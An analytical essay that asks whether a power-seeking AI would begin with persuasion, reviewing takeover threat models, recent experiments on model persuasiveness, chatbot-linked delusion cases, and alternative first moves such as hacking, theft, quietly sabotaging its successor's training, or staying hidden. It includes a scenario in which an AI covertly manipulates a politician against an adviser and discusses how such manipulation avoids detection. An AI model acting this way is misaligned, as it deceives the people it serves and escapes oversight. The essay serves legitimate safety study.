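Bostrom's book treats persuasion as one of six "superpowers" that he thought would help an AI take control of the world, without giving it special importance. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary from an online reading group, lists the six as improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Social manipulation would help the AI escape human control, gain support and steer what people do. But an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so being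 more persuasive than the best salesperson would fall far short.

Bostrom's scenario also puts the intelligence explosion first. The AI then makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and, if necessary, escapes. The reading group's *Superintelligence 8* suggests how persuasion could come earlier. An AI with only that superpower might persuade human AI researchers to help it gain the others.

Six years later, *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) considered persuasive AI that needs neither general intelligence nor goals of its own. Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, was thinking of tools that people and ideological movements would use, such as news feeds that select stories to push a view, or software that coaches someone through a conversation. He expected progress to be slow and defences to improve too, but thought small gains could matter a great deal. If one idea spreads 10%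 more effectively than its rival in each round of sharing, after 24 rounds it has reached about ten times as many people as the rival.

In a 2021 essay, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes explained why persuasion might arrive before long-term planning. A model can practise persuasion in conversations that last minutes or hours. It can copy skilled humans, and the other person's replies show immediately whether it is succeeding. Even if the goal is to change what people believe several days later, that is much easier to train for than acting in the world over months or years. Barnes also proposed a demanding test in which people talk to an AI for as long as they like, after being warned that it may lie to them and show them fake evidence. The AI is highly persuasive if about half of them trust it more than their other sources of information for the next few days.

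Barnes still thought the threat was perhaps a tenth as large as that from more standard failures to align AI with human intentions. One reason for doubt was that evolution would have selected against people whom any stranger could talk into anything, so short conversations with untrusted parties shouldn't change behaviour much. Barnes thought that months with a trusted companion or assistant could have much more effect. But such products would take several years to spread and change opinions, so they would matter mainly if takeoff were fairly slow.

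The best-known forecast is a post by Altman from 25 October 2023, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces. He predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and thought this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". He didn't say what would count as superhuman. In *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) describes experiments in which models were more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. On a loose reading, the forecast has therefore come true, but Barnes's test would be much harder to pass.

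Altman's forecast is about the order in which a system gains abilities, but the system might use them in a different order. One that learned to persuade early might still start with something else, or do nothing for years. To conclude that a system would turn to persuasion first, we also need reasons why it would choose persuasion over its other options.

### Reasons to begin with words

A language model needs no tools to persuade someone, because it can do so through the text it writes to the user. A chatbot with no web access, like Vinge's prisoner, would therefore have to start with persuasion. The argument is much weaker for agents, which can also act through tools. Text also leaves out much of what makes some people persuasive. In the comments on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay about how much persuasive skill a takeover would require, one reader points out that the cult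 leader Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games as well as arguments. Models can now produce speech and video, which provide some of what text lacks, but not all of it.

Leading models also have an enormous audience, since more than a billion people use AI. In October 2025, Altman said on Conversations with Tyler that a tenth of the world's population would use ChatGPT that week. If a billion people each spent ten minutes a day talking with AI, it would take about 21 million people talking eight hours a day to supply as much conversation. AI removes what Barnes identified as the main bottleneck on human persuasion, the time needed to talk with people one-to-one.

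Each conversation normally runs separately, so a model talking to one user has no record of what it has told another. That makes a coordinated campaign difficult unless the copies share a memory or can leave one another notes. But copies with the same weights also have the same tendencies, so they might all push users in the same direction without communicating. The company running the model controls its access to users and could notice this if it compared enough conversations. Users could also notice it by comparing their own.

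Training might make a model good at persuasion. In the words of *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), developers have deliberately trained recent models "to elicit specific psychological reactions from human users", and human approval is one such reaction. It is also easier to reward a model for convincing people than for being right, because anyone can report whether an explanation convinced them, but checking whether it is correct may take an expert. A model trained on such reports will learn to be convincing, even about things that are false.

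Approval at the end of a chat is a poor measure of influence, though, because the easiest way to get it is often to agree. To get better at changing what people do, a model would need feedback on what they did afterwards. *my brush with superhuman persuasion* suggests that a company could get this feedback by training a model on a large population of real users to sell products for a commission, with every purchase counting as a success. Simulated users would help less, because the model would learn to exploit quirks in them that real people don't have. This reason to expect persuasion first therefore depends on what companies choose to train for. Much recent progress has come from training on mathematics and programming, where a computer checks the answer and being persuasive doesn't help.

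People control most of what an ambitious system would lack, including chips, money, legal authority and permission to act. An engineer can give an agent access to a server, and a government can approve a data centre. Getting permission is also safer for the system than stealing, because the owner has no reason to look for an intruder or take the resource back. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* adds that AI could use persuasion before it has robots or factories, for instance to build support for its plans to automate the economy.

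But a system may not need unusual persuasive skill to get these things. Companies already give agents more access because it saves labour, and they build data centres because customers pay for the output. A model could gain responsibilities just by doing good work, without manipulating anyone, and observers would then find it hard to tell whether it had sought the influence.

That ambiguity is probably the best reason to expect persuasion early. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* illustrates it with a busy politician whose AI wants to sideline a longtime adviser. The AI has already proved its worth, because the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs after the politician ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill. Now the AI reports that the adviser is disloyal. Over the next month, it helps bring about a think tank report that casts doubt on the adviser's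 record and emails from voters demanding action on an issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for arguments against the accusation, the AI presents the weakest ones it can find.

An AI could do most of this without lying, just by choosing which facts to mention. A failed attempt would also do it little harm, because advice that the politician rejects still looks like ordinary advice, whereas a break-in may leave traces in a computer's logs. Persuasion therefore keeps $p$ low in the earlier calculation.

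Manipulation is hard to prove from a single conversation but much easier to prove from thousands. Suppose a model recommends the more expensive of two software systems half the time, but 55% of the time when the purchase would also give the model more computing power. Someone who asked it ten questions would not notice. A tester who put about 1,600 cases of each kind to the model would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This works only if the model behaves the same way in tests as with real clients, and a model that was hiding its aims would have a reason to behave differently in tests.

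### How a slight advantage could be enough

Astral Codex Ten argues that superhuman persuasion would look like an AI a step or two beyond the most charismatic person you know, rather than the something like hypnosis that many people imagine when they dismiss the idea. The best human persuaders are rare extremes in a population of billions, as the sprinter Usain Bolt is, and it would be a strange coincidence if the most extreme human also marked the limit of what is possible. This makes it likely that an AI could be more persuasive than the best humans, but it doesn't show how much more it could achieve, because listeners, unlike a running track, resist. The essay itself only weakly predicts that superhuman persuasion is possible.

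*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI would need to be only slightly more persuasive than humans to take over a country, because people have done so with human-level skill. An AI could pick a promising politician and help that person rise. It could improve its odds by backing many such people, dropping those who failed and concentrating on those who made progress.

A shorter route is to persuade a few well-placed people. The head of a leading AI company, for example, controls models that write much of the world's software and talk to a large part of its population. If that person came to trust the AI completely, the AI could get spyware into the code or gain access to all those users without persuading anyone else.

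The other route relies on many willing helpers. Some users already act on behalf of chatbots they have become attached to, even when doing so badly harms them. One commenter on the essay imagines a likeable but not especially intelligent AI that brings together five fairly talented people who would otherwise never have met. They trust one another because they all trust the AI. Each contributes a different skill, and together they might win a politician's favor for the AI or discredit its critics.

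The value of a slight advantage in persuasion depends on how many people have to agree. The table compares a persuader who has a 50% chance of winning over each person with one who has a 60% chance, assuming people decide independently.

| Who has to agree | Chance of success at 50% per person | At 60% per person |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 5 people | 97% | 99% |
| All 5 people | 3% | 8% |
| A majority of 5 | 50% | 68% |
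| A majority of 101 | 50% | 98% |

Being more persuasive hardly matters when the system needs only one helper, because an ordinary persuader who kept trying would eventually find one too. It matters most in large votes, where a slightly better chance of persuading each person makes winning nearly certain. However, real voters talk to one another, and one who feels manipulated can warn the rest.

The risk of exposure also limits the strategy of approaching many people at once. If each of 100 approaches has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 87%. But if each approach also carries a 1% chance that the person reports it, the chance of at least one report is 63%. The strategy is therefore safe only if the approaches look innocent, so the argument from a slight advantage depends on the argument about detection.

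*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* predicts that a superintelligence would find much faster routes to power than persuasion. These might include hacking, money or research. The essay therefore supports only the weaker claim that persuasion could be enough, not the claim that it would come first.

### Whether people would push back

The essay began as a reply to a friend who thought that societies would resist. People grow suspicious, compare notes and adapt, whereas software stays vulnerable until someone fixes it. Rivals for power also watch one another, so anyone who gains influence unusually fast attracts opposition. The economist Tyler Cowen made a simpler version of this argument when he interviewed Altman, saying that as a professor he finds people "pretty hard to persuade".

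The essay responds with the examples of Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon, who all overcame such resistance. Luck and crisis helped them, but an AI could also wait for a crisis, and AI itself may cause one by putting many people out of work. These examples show that resistance sometimes fails, but not that anyone can count on defeating it, because many would-be dictators failed for each one who succeeded. Lenin himself failed for years before the First World War gave him his chance. A language model may not have years, since its developer is likely to replace it within months and its competitors are close behind.

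*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* gives a better answer, which is that people can't resist influence they don't notice. Someone whose AI assistant summarises the news and sorts the mail may never see evidence against the assistant. Even people who see that evidence may not change their minds, just as tobacco executives insisted for decades that smoking was safe. Officials who refuse to rely on AI may also fall behind those who take its advice, which is usually excellent.

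Competing AI systems could expose one another's manipulation if someone has them check each other's work and they don't collude. Even then, a politician who hears two brilliant AI advisers disagree may side with the one they already prefer. The essay also suggests not giving a large shared memory to the copies of a model used across a government, which would make it harder for them to coordinate a false story.

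When ChatGPT was role-playing or helping with fiction, it sometimes encouraged delusions in users who were close to a mental health crisis. OpenAI restricted the model in 2025, but only after the harm had become visible, and the restrictions annoyed most of its other users. Altman thought the company could deal with such obvious cases, and worried more about subtle persuasion that affects everyone.

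Resistance is therefore likely to work best against mass persuasion, which millions of people see and some complain about, and least well against an adviser who speaks privately to a few powerful people and is nearly always right.

### What the influence would be for

Even if a system could persuade people to do what it suggests, it would still need them to run the power stations and repair the chip factories. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asks what an AI that can't run civilisation without humans would do with its power, and how the result would differ from a chief executive persuading everyone to live by a fixed set of values. Another commenter replies that the AI would convince people it was safe, get robots built faster, and take over once the robots could do the work.

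AI could need human labour for a long time. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI could maintain and expand its own physical infrastructure without any human labour. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median forecast is 50 years. He points out that sidewalk delivery robots worked well six years ago and still aren't everywhere. He also thinks much of the knowledge that keeps chip factories running exists only in their workers' heads.

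Both accept that there could be a halfway stage, in which an AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry them out. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before AI can do without people. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, and he doubts they would put up with it.

The objection counts against the idea that a persuasive AI could quickly dispose of humanity, but persuasion could still be useful. A system that depends on people's labour would lose it by killing or openly fighting them, so it has more reason to keep them cooperative than a self-sufficient system would. It also wouldn't need a robot economy to get more chips, avoid being switched off or influence how its developer trains the next model.

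Dependence lengthens the time the persuasion has to last. If people had a 10% chance each year of discovering what the system was doing, it would have a 35% chance of staying hidden for Cotra's ten years and about a 0.5% chance of staying hidden for Lee's fifty. The yearly risk might fall as people came to rely on the system for their information, or it might rise because millions of workers would be involved in the secret plan and could notice that something was wrong.

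## How persuasive language models are today

In text conversations with strangers, the best language models now change people's opinions more than champion debaters and professional fundraisers do. The effects are moderate, and most fade within months. The studies also used paid volunteers with little at stake, whereas a system seeking influence would need particular people to do things even though they might lose a great deal by doing them.

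### Models against expert persuaders

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), in which researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford and the London School of Economics ran four experiments and analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or one of six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

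The models moved people about 13 points further towards the assigned view than the control conversation did. Every group of humans achieved less.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect, in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice, after a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About three hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
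| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they improved so little that it could have been chance. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect larger than the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed the proposal at first, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

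In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a chat with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

In September 2026, the researchers asked participants in the policy experiments for their opinions again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation about four and a half months later.

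### Why the models did better

The models' average message had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Over a whole conversation, a model wrote roughly 1,900 words and a coached debater roughly 280.

When the researchers held the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of the claims were false.

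The models' advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much information they supply, rather than from unusual insight into the person they are talking to. The rules of the experiment may have increased this advantage, because human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner could do both. The advantage might also be smaller in a spoken conversation, where both sides talk at about the same speed. But much persuasion now happens in writing, and nobody would limit the AI's typing speed outside an experiment.

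### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared models with one another rather than with people. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The researchers used a language model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The gains below are in points on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement.

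| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| 10 times the training compute | 1.6 |
| 100 times the training compute | 3.2 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
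| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |

A model's size affects its persuasiveness less than many people feared. The two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed in persuasiveness by more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. The researchers found no reliable effect of size among commercial models, which companies post-train in different ways.

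Personalisation matters even less, though an earlier experiment suggested otherwise. In that study of 900 people, which Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues summarise in a paper discussed below, GPT-4 with personal information had 81% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. An 81% increase in odds raises a 50% chance only to 64%. The comparison also changes both the persuader and the information, so it can't show how much the information alone added.

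The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were rated accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share fell to 62%, from 78% with other instructions. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, they estimated a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, with almost 30% of claims inaccurate. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people, because telling a model to make up information produced more false claims but no significant gain in persuasion. A model that tries to supply as many facts as possible probably runs out of true ones.

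### What rapid growth would add

The weak effect of size gives a rough idea of how persuasion might change during an intelligence explosion. *Situational Awareness* forecasts that automated researchers could achieve a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year. If better algorithms increase persuasion as much as the equivalent amount of extra compute, and the trend holds, the gain is

$$1.59 \times \log_{10}(100{,}000) = 1.59 \times 5 \approx 8 \text{ points}.$$

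A model that now moves people by 13 points would then move them by about 21. That is a considerable improvement, but most people who strongly disagreed with the model would still disagree afterwards. A system could therefore become vastly better at AI research but only moderately better at changing minds.

This extrapolation goes well beyond the data. It could be too high, because opinions may get harder to move the further they have already moved, and people can read only a limited number of claims in 14 minutes. It could also be too low, because an intelligence explosion would produce better post-training, which has a larger effect than model size. A superintelligent system might also discover ways of persuading people that no present model uses, and a trend fitted to today's models can't account for those.

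Still, the evidence suggests that a jump to extreme persuasive ability is more likely to come from a change in training than from model size alone, whether or not anyone intended the change to affect persuasion. The company would need to test each new version of a model, because testing only when it builds a bigger one would have missed the change in GPT-4o.

### Training small models to persuade

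Developers can also aim for persuasion directly, which can make even a small model more persuasive. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a small open model with 8 billion weights wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest prediction. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, as much as the older GPT-4o achieved on its own. The system still needed a large model, because the trained version of GPT-4o chose the replies. The method selects replies without changing the small model's weights, so it isn't reinforcement learning.

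The experiments that did use reinforcement learning tested it only on simulated people. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) trained a model with 3 billion weights to change another language model's position on a seven-point scale. Training raised its average gain over three rounds of conversation from 0.21 to 0.38. Larger models did better without this training, with gains of 0.62 for GPT-4o and 1.27 for DeepSeek-R1.

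More recent training methods produce larger improvements. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a model with 4 billion weights on conversations about subjects such as healthcare and financial advice. The difficulty with a long conversation is that a final yes or no doesn't show which message helped. After each reply, they therefore made a temporary copy of the conversation and asked the simulated target three yes-or-no questions, for instance whether it was more open to the proposal than before. They scored each answer by the probabilities that the target model assigned to the two words,

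$$s = p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}},$$

and rewarded the persuader whenever the average score went up. The persuader also earned a reward at the end that depended mainly on whether the target agreed to the proposal.

The trained model won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model without such training. It had learned to start by asking about the target's concerns, then propose a detailed plan and ask for a commitment. It also succeeded 45% and 75% of the time with two target models that were not used in its training, so the tactics it learned did not work only on one opponent.

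These results don't show that the method would work on people, because a developer can't read probabilities directly from a person's mind. They do suggest that changing beliefs and winning agreement are partly separate skills. When the researchers doubled the weight on the belief scores, the model changed its targets' beliefs just as much but won full agreement only 30% of the time.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) did test small trained models on human readers. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, they asked 835 Americans to read short texts on ten political questions. They trained a model with 8 billion weights, first on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests, and then on examples of persuasive writing. The second stage increased the model's persuasive effect by 0.30 standard deviations, though part of that gain may have come from repairing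 damage the first stage had done to its writing. Further training on pairs of better and worse arguments added almost nothing. In the *Levers* experiments, training on successful conversations brought no significant gain.

### The reviews that found little or no difference

A careful review from December 2025 seems to contradict the experiments with expert humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no consistent difference between models and people. The combined difference, measured in Hedges' g, was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Hedges' g is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If the standard deviation were 25 points on a 100-point scale, a g of 0.02 would be half a point,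 and the AI's leads of 4.1 to 8.2 points over the groups of humans in the 2026 experiments would be a g of roughly 0.16 to 0.33.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from what the studies tested. The review covers research up to May 2025, and five of its twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In seven of the twelve, people read a single message rather than having a conversation. This format takes away the models' main advantage, because a human writer has time to prepare and the model can't follow up with many more facts. In the *Levers* experiments, conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

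The review's figures support this explanation only weakly. Its results varied much more between studies than chance would produce, and an analysis of model, format and topic together found that single messages were less persuasive than conversations. But that analysis estimated five effects from only twelve results. It also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe and suggests that the analysis was fitting noise.

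A newer review, *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026), gives a result more favourable to the models. It built a system of AI agents that searches for studies and combines their results automatically. On the same question, the system found a g of 0.143, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.23. *AutoSynthesis* describes this as close agreement with the human review because the two estimates differ by less than 0.20. That tolerance is too generous here, since "no difference" and "a clear advantage for AI" would count as the same answer. The system also allowed comparisons with messages that no human had written for the purpose, and it included a study that measured which messages people preferred, not whether they were persuaded. Its estimate is therefore weak evidence that the models' advantage has grown.

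The 2026 experiments are a better guide to present models because they used recent models in real conversations against people who had strong reasons to win. However, one research team ran them all on one platform, and several team members also worked on the other recent experiments described here. Similar results from unconnected teams would make the conclusion much more reliable.

### From opinions to actions

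A system that changes people's opinions won't necessarily change their behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 British adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The main test was whether people would sign a real petition with their name and email address. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

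Different methods worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A combination of all the strategies got the most, at 23.7 points. The researchers found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures, but they could have missed a moderate one because one experiment had only 15 conditions and the other only 8.

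The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A model can evidently get sympathetic people to do something easy that they hadn't got around to. That would help a system that needed many willing helpers, but it would be much less useful against someone with a reason to refuse.

A quiz experiment comes closer to that situation, because participants lost money when they accepted bad advice. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers to ten questions, each with two options. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human with a financial incentive, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

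| Persuader | Chose the right answer when the persuader argued for it | Chose the wrong answer when the persuader argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 46% |
| Paid human | 85% | 35% |

Claude was better at misleading people than the humans were, but the quiz takers still followed its bad advice only 46% of the time, and some of them would have chosen the wrong answer without any advice. Claude's influence declined over the course of the quiz, while the human persuaders' influence did not. The paper attributes this to people learning that the AI was unreliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so a current one might do better. But the decline suggests that a system that repeatedly misled the same person would lose influence if that person could check the results.

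### Attachment and delusions

Outside the laboratory, some people talk to one chatbot for months and come to rely on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) collects such cases and argues that they proved Altman's forecast right. The cases are serious, but some are better supported by evidence than others.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o is well documented. When OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about its model GPT-5.1, users filled the discussion with complaints about losing the older GPT-4o, which many had found more empathetic. An OpenAI developer later described GPT-4o as "misaligned". According to The Decoder, the company reportedly knew that the model's flattery was risky but released it anyway because the flattery kept people using the product. The users' complaints don't establish that this was the company's motive.

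Doctors have also described people whose delusions involved a chatbot. In one published case, a 26-year-old woman believed her dead brother was speaking to her through one. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warns that chatbots can confirm false beliefs when nobody else is there to correct them. The popular label "AI psychosis", which is not a medical diagnosis, covers both delusions that a chatbot may have set off and delusions that it made worse. A case report usually can't show which happened, or whether the person would have become ill anyway.

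A chatbot led a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man from New Jersey to set out for a meeting at an invented address. He had become attached to the chatbot, a persona called "Big sis Billie" on Facebook Messenger. It encouraged him to believe that it was real and gave him the address. He fell on the way and later died of his injuries.

Other claims are still allegations. A mother in Florida sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense relationship with a chatbot persona, took his own life. A judge refused to dismiss the case early, which only allowed it to go ahead. Another family sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, and the company denies that it caused the death. In both cases it is easier to establish that long and disturbing conversations took place than to establish what effect they had. The Decoder also attributes to OpenAI a figure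 of well over two million people a week suffering psychological harm from AI. It doesn't explain how the company counted them, and people already in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot.

These cases show that a model can influence some people far more than a 14-minute experiment would suggest, but not that it is unusually skilled at persuasion. The chatbots mostly agreed with people, were always available and happened to reach some who were vulnerable. With so many users, even a very rare reaction will produce many cases. A system that needed a particular engineer's help couldn't count on that engineer being vulnerable, and it would have to lead the engineer towards a specific action instead of reinforcing existing beliefs.

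### How far this is from the scenario

A survey participant loses nothing by moving from 40 to 53 on a scale of agreement, but an engineer who gives an AI system unauthorised access to a server could lose their job. The engineer also has time to think and colleagues to ask. No experiment has tested whether a model can get a determined person to do something like that. The closest evidence is the quiz, where only a few small payments were at stake and most people still resisted.

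The average effect also doesn't show how much the effect varied from person to person, which matters most when a plan depends on a few people. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13, or that a quarter of the participants moved by 52 and the rest not at all. The first pattern would be more useful for winning a vote, and the second for finding one willing engineer among many.

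Another obstacle is that few people would choose to spend a quarter of an hour arguing with a stranger's chatbot. The participants were paid, and the conversations that changed opinions most were long and full of facts. But people in the *Levers* experiments didn't seem to find the discussions unpleasant, since they stayed for an average of seven exchanges although they could leave after two.

The experiments may understate the danger in another respect, because the persuaders were strangers and most participants discussed a given issue only once. Barnes expected months with a trusted assistant to have much more effect, and such an assistant could return to a subject repeatedly. In the *Levers* experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Suppose each conversation moves a person by 13 points, and the effects add up but keep fading by 60% a month. With one conversation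 a month, the total effect would level off at about 22 points. With one a week, it would reach almost 70, which is hard to believe, since people tire of hearing the same case and those in the quiz became less persuadable with repetition. The most important thing to measure next is therefore how quickly the effects stop adding up, which would take a study that follows people and their assistants for months.

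## The case for other first moves

A system that sought influence would have at least four alternatives to persuasion. It could break into computer systems, earn or steal money, steer the research that builds its successor, or stay quiet until it was stronger. The table compares all five options by whether the system has the ability, whether it has the access, how likely people are to detect the move, and whether the system could recover if it failed.

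| First move | Ability today | Access | Chance of detection | Recovery from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Better than experts in short text chats, untested on people with much to lose | Any conversation | Low with one trusting user, high in a mass campaign | Usually easy, because rejected advice still looks like advice |
| Hacking | Very strong on test networks | Tools and a network connection | High if defenders are watching, otherwise uncertain | Hard, because a break-in prompts an investigation |
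| Money | Strong at simulated theft, mixed at ordinary paid work | Accounts, which people control | Low for honest work, high for theft | Easy after a bad trade, hard after a theft |
| Steering the successor | Can change code and data, but may not be able to control the result | Already there inside an AI company | Low for one small change, higher for many | Often easy, because sabotage can look like a mistake |
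| Staying quiet | Needs a goal that lasts | None needed | Very low | Easy, unless the developer replaces the system first |

### Skills that a computer can check

The best argument against persuasion coming first is that models improve fastest at skills that can be checked automatically, such as programming and mathematics. Hacking can also be checked this way, because an attack on a test network either gets in or fails.

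Persuasion gives much noisier feedback. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of a model moves opinions by one point more than the old version, on a 100-point scale where people's scores have a standard deviation of 25. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the developer needs about

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 25^2}{1^2} = 9{,}800$$

conversations with each version. At 14 minutes each, that is about 4,600 hours of people's time to compare two versions once. Asking people for their opinions beforehand reduces the number, and simulated listeners are quicker but less reliable.

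Evolution gives a second reason to expect persuasion to lag. Our ancestors gained allies and status by winning people over, and they lost food, mates or their lives when someone fooled them. Natural selection has therefore probably improved both persuasion and resistance to it for a very long time. Skill at number theory or programming made no difference to our ancestors' survival, so the best human mathematicians may be much further below the limit of what is possible than the best human persuaders. Chan and colleagues also think that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields, such as hacking and mathematics, long before it becomes superhuman in general.

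In this year's experiments, models out-persuaded champion debaters in text, which complicates the argument. Persuasion was hardly late if all that matters is when a model first beats the experts. But the models' lead is modest and seems to come mostly from writing speed, whereas in mathematics Claude has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Hacking ability also seems to be improving faster than persuasion. As of February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of hacking task that leading models complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing almost sixfold a year. The next two leading models beat that trend. The persuasion experiments show no gain of that size, though the units aren't comparable.

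The evolutionary argument is the weaker of the two, because defences that evolved against other people may not work against a trusted assistant. Both arguments are reasons to expect persuasion to improve more slowly than hacking, but neither implies a limit on how persuasive a model could become.

### Hacking, and the first skill that governments noticed

Scott Alexander, the *AI 2027* co-author who writes Astral Codex Ten, expects hacking to be "(one of) the first geopolitically relevant AI skills". He predicts that AI will scare people with hacking before biological weapons, because AI is improving especially fast at programming, hacking needs no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He also expects governments to come under intense pressure to step in once AI masters hacking.

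Events in 2026 have mostly followed this forecast. In April, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes models that can now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, and in October it set up three tiers of access for security professionals.

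Governments reacted within weeks. According to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), officials in several countries met with banks to assess the risk, and by early May the White House was considering rules for releasing new models. Many security specialists thought the alarm was excessive. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned about AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the warning as an admission that nobody can now keep malicious users from getting these abilities.

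Alexander was right that hacking would worry governments. But it worries them even when criminals or rival armies direct it, so his forecast doesn't show that a system with its own aims would start by hacking.

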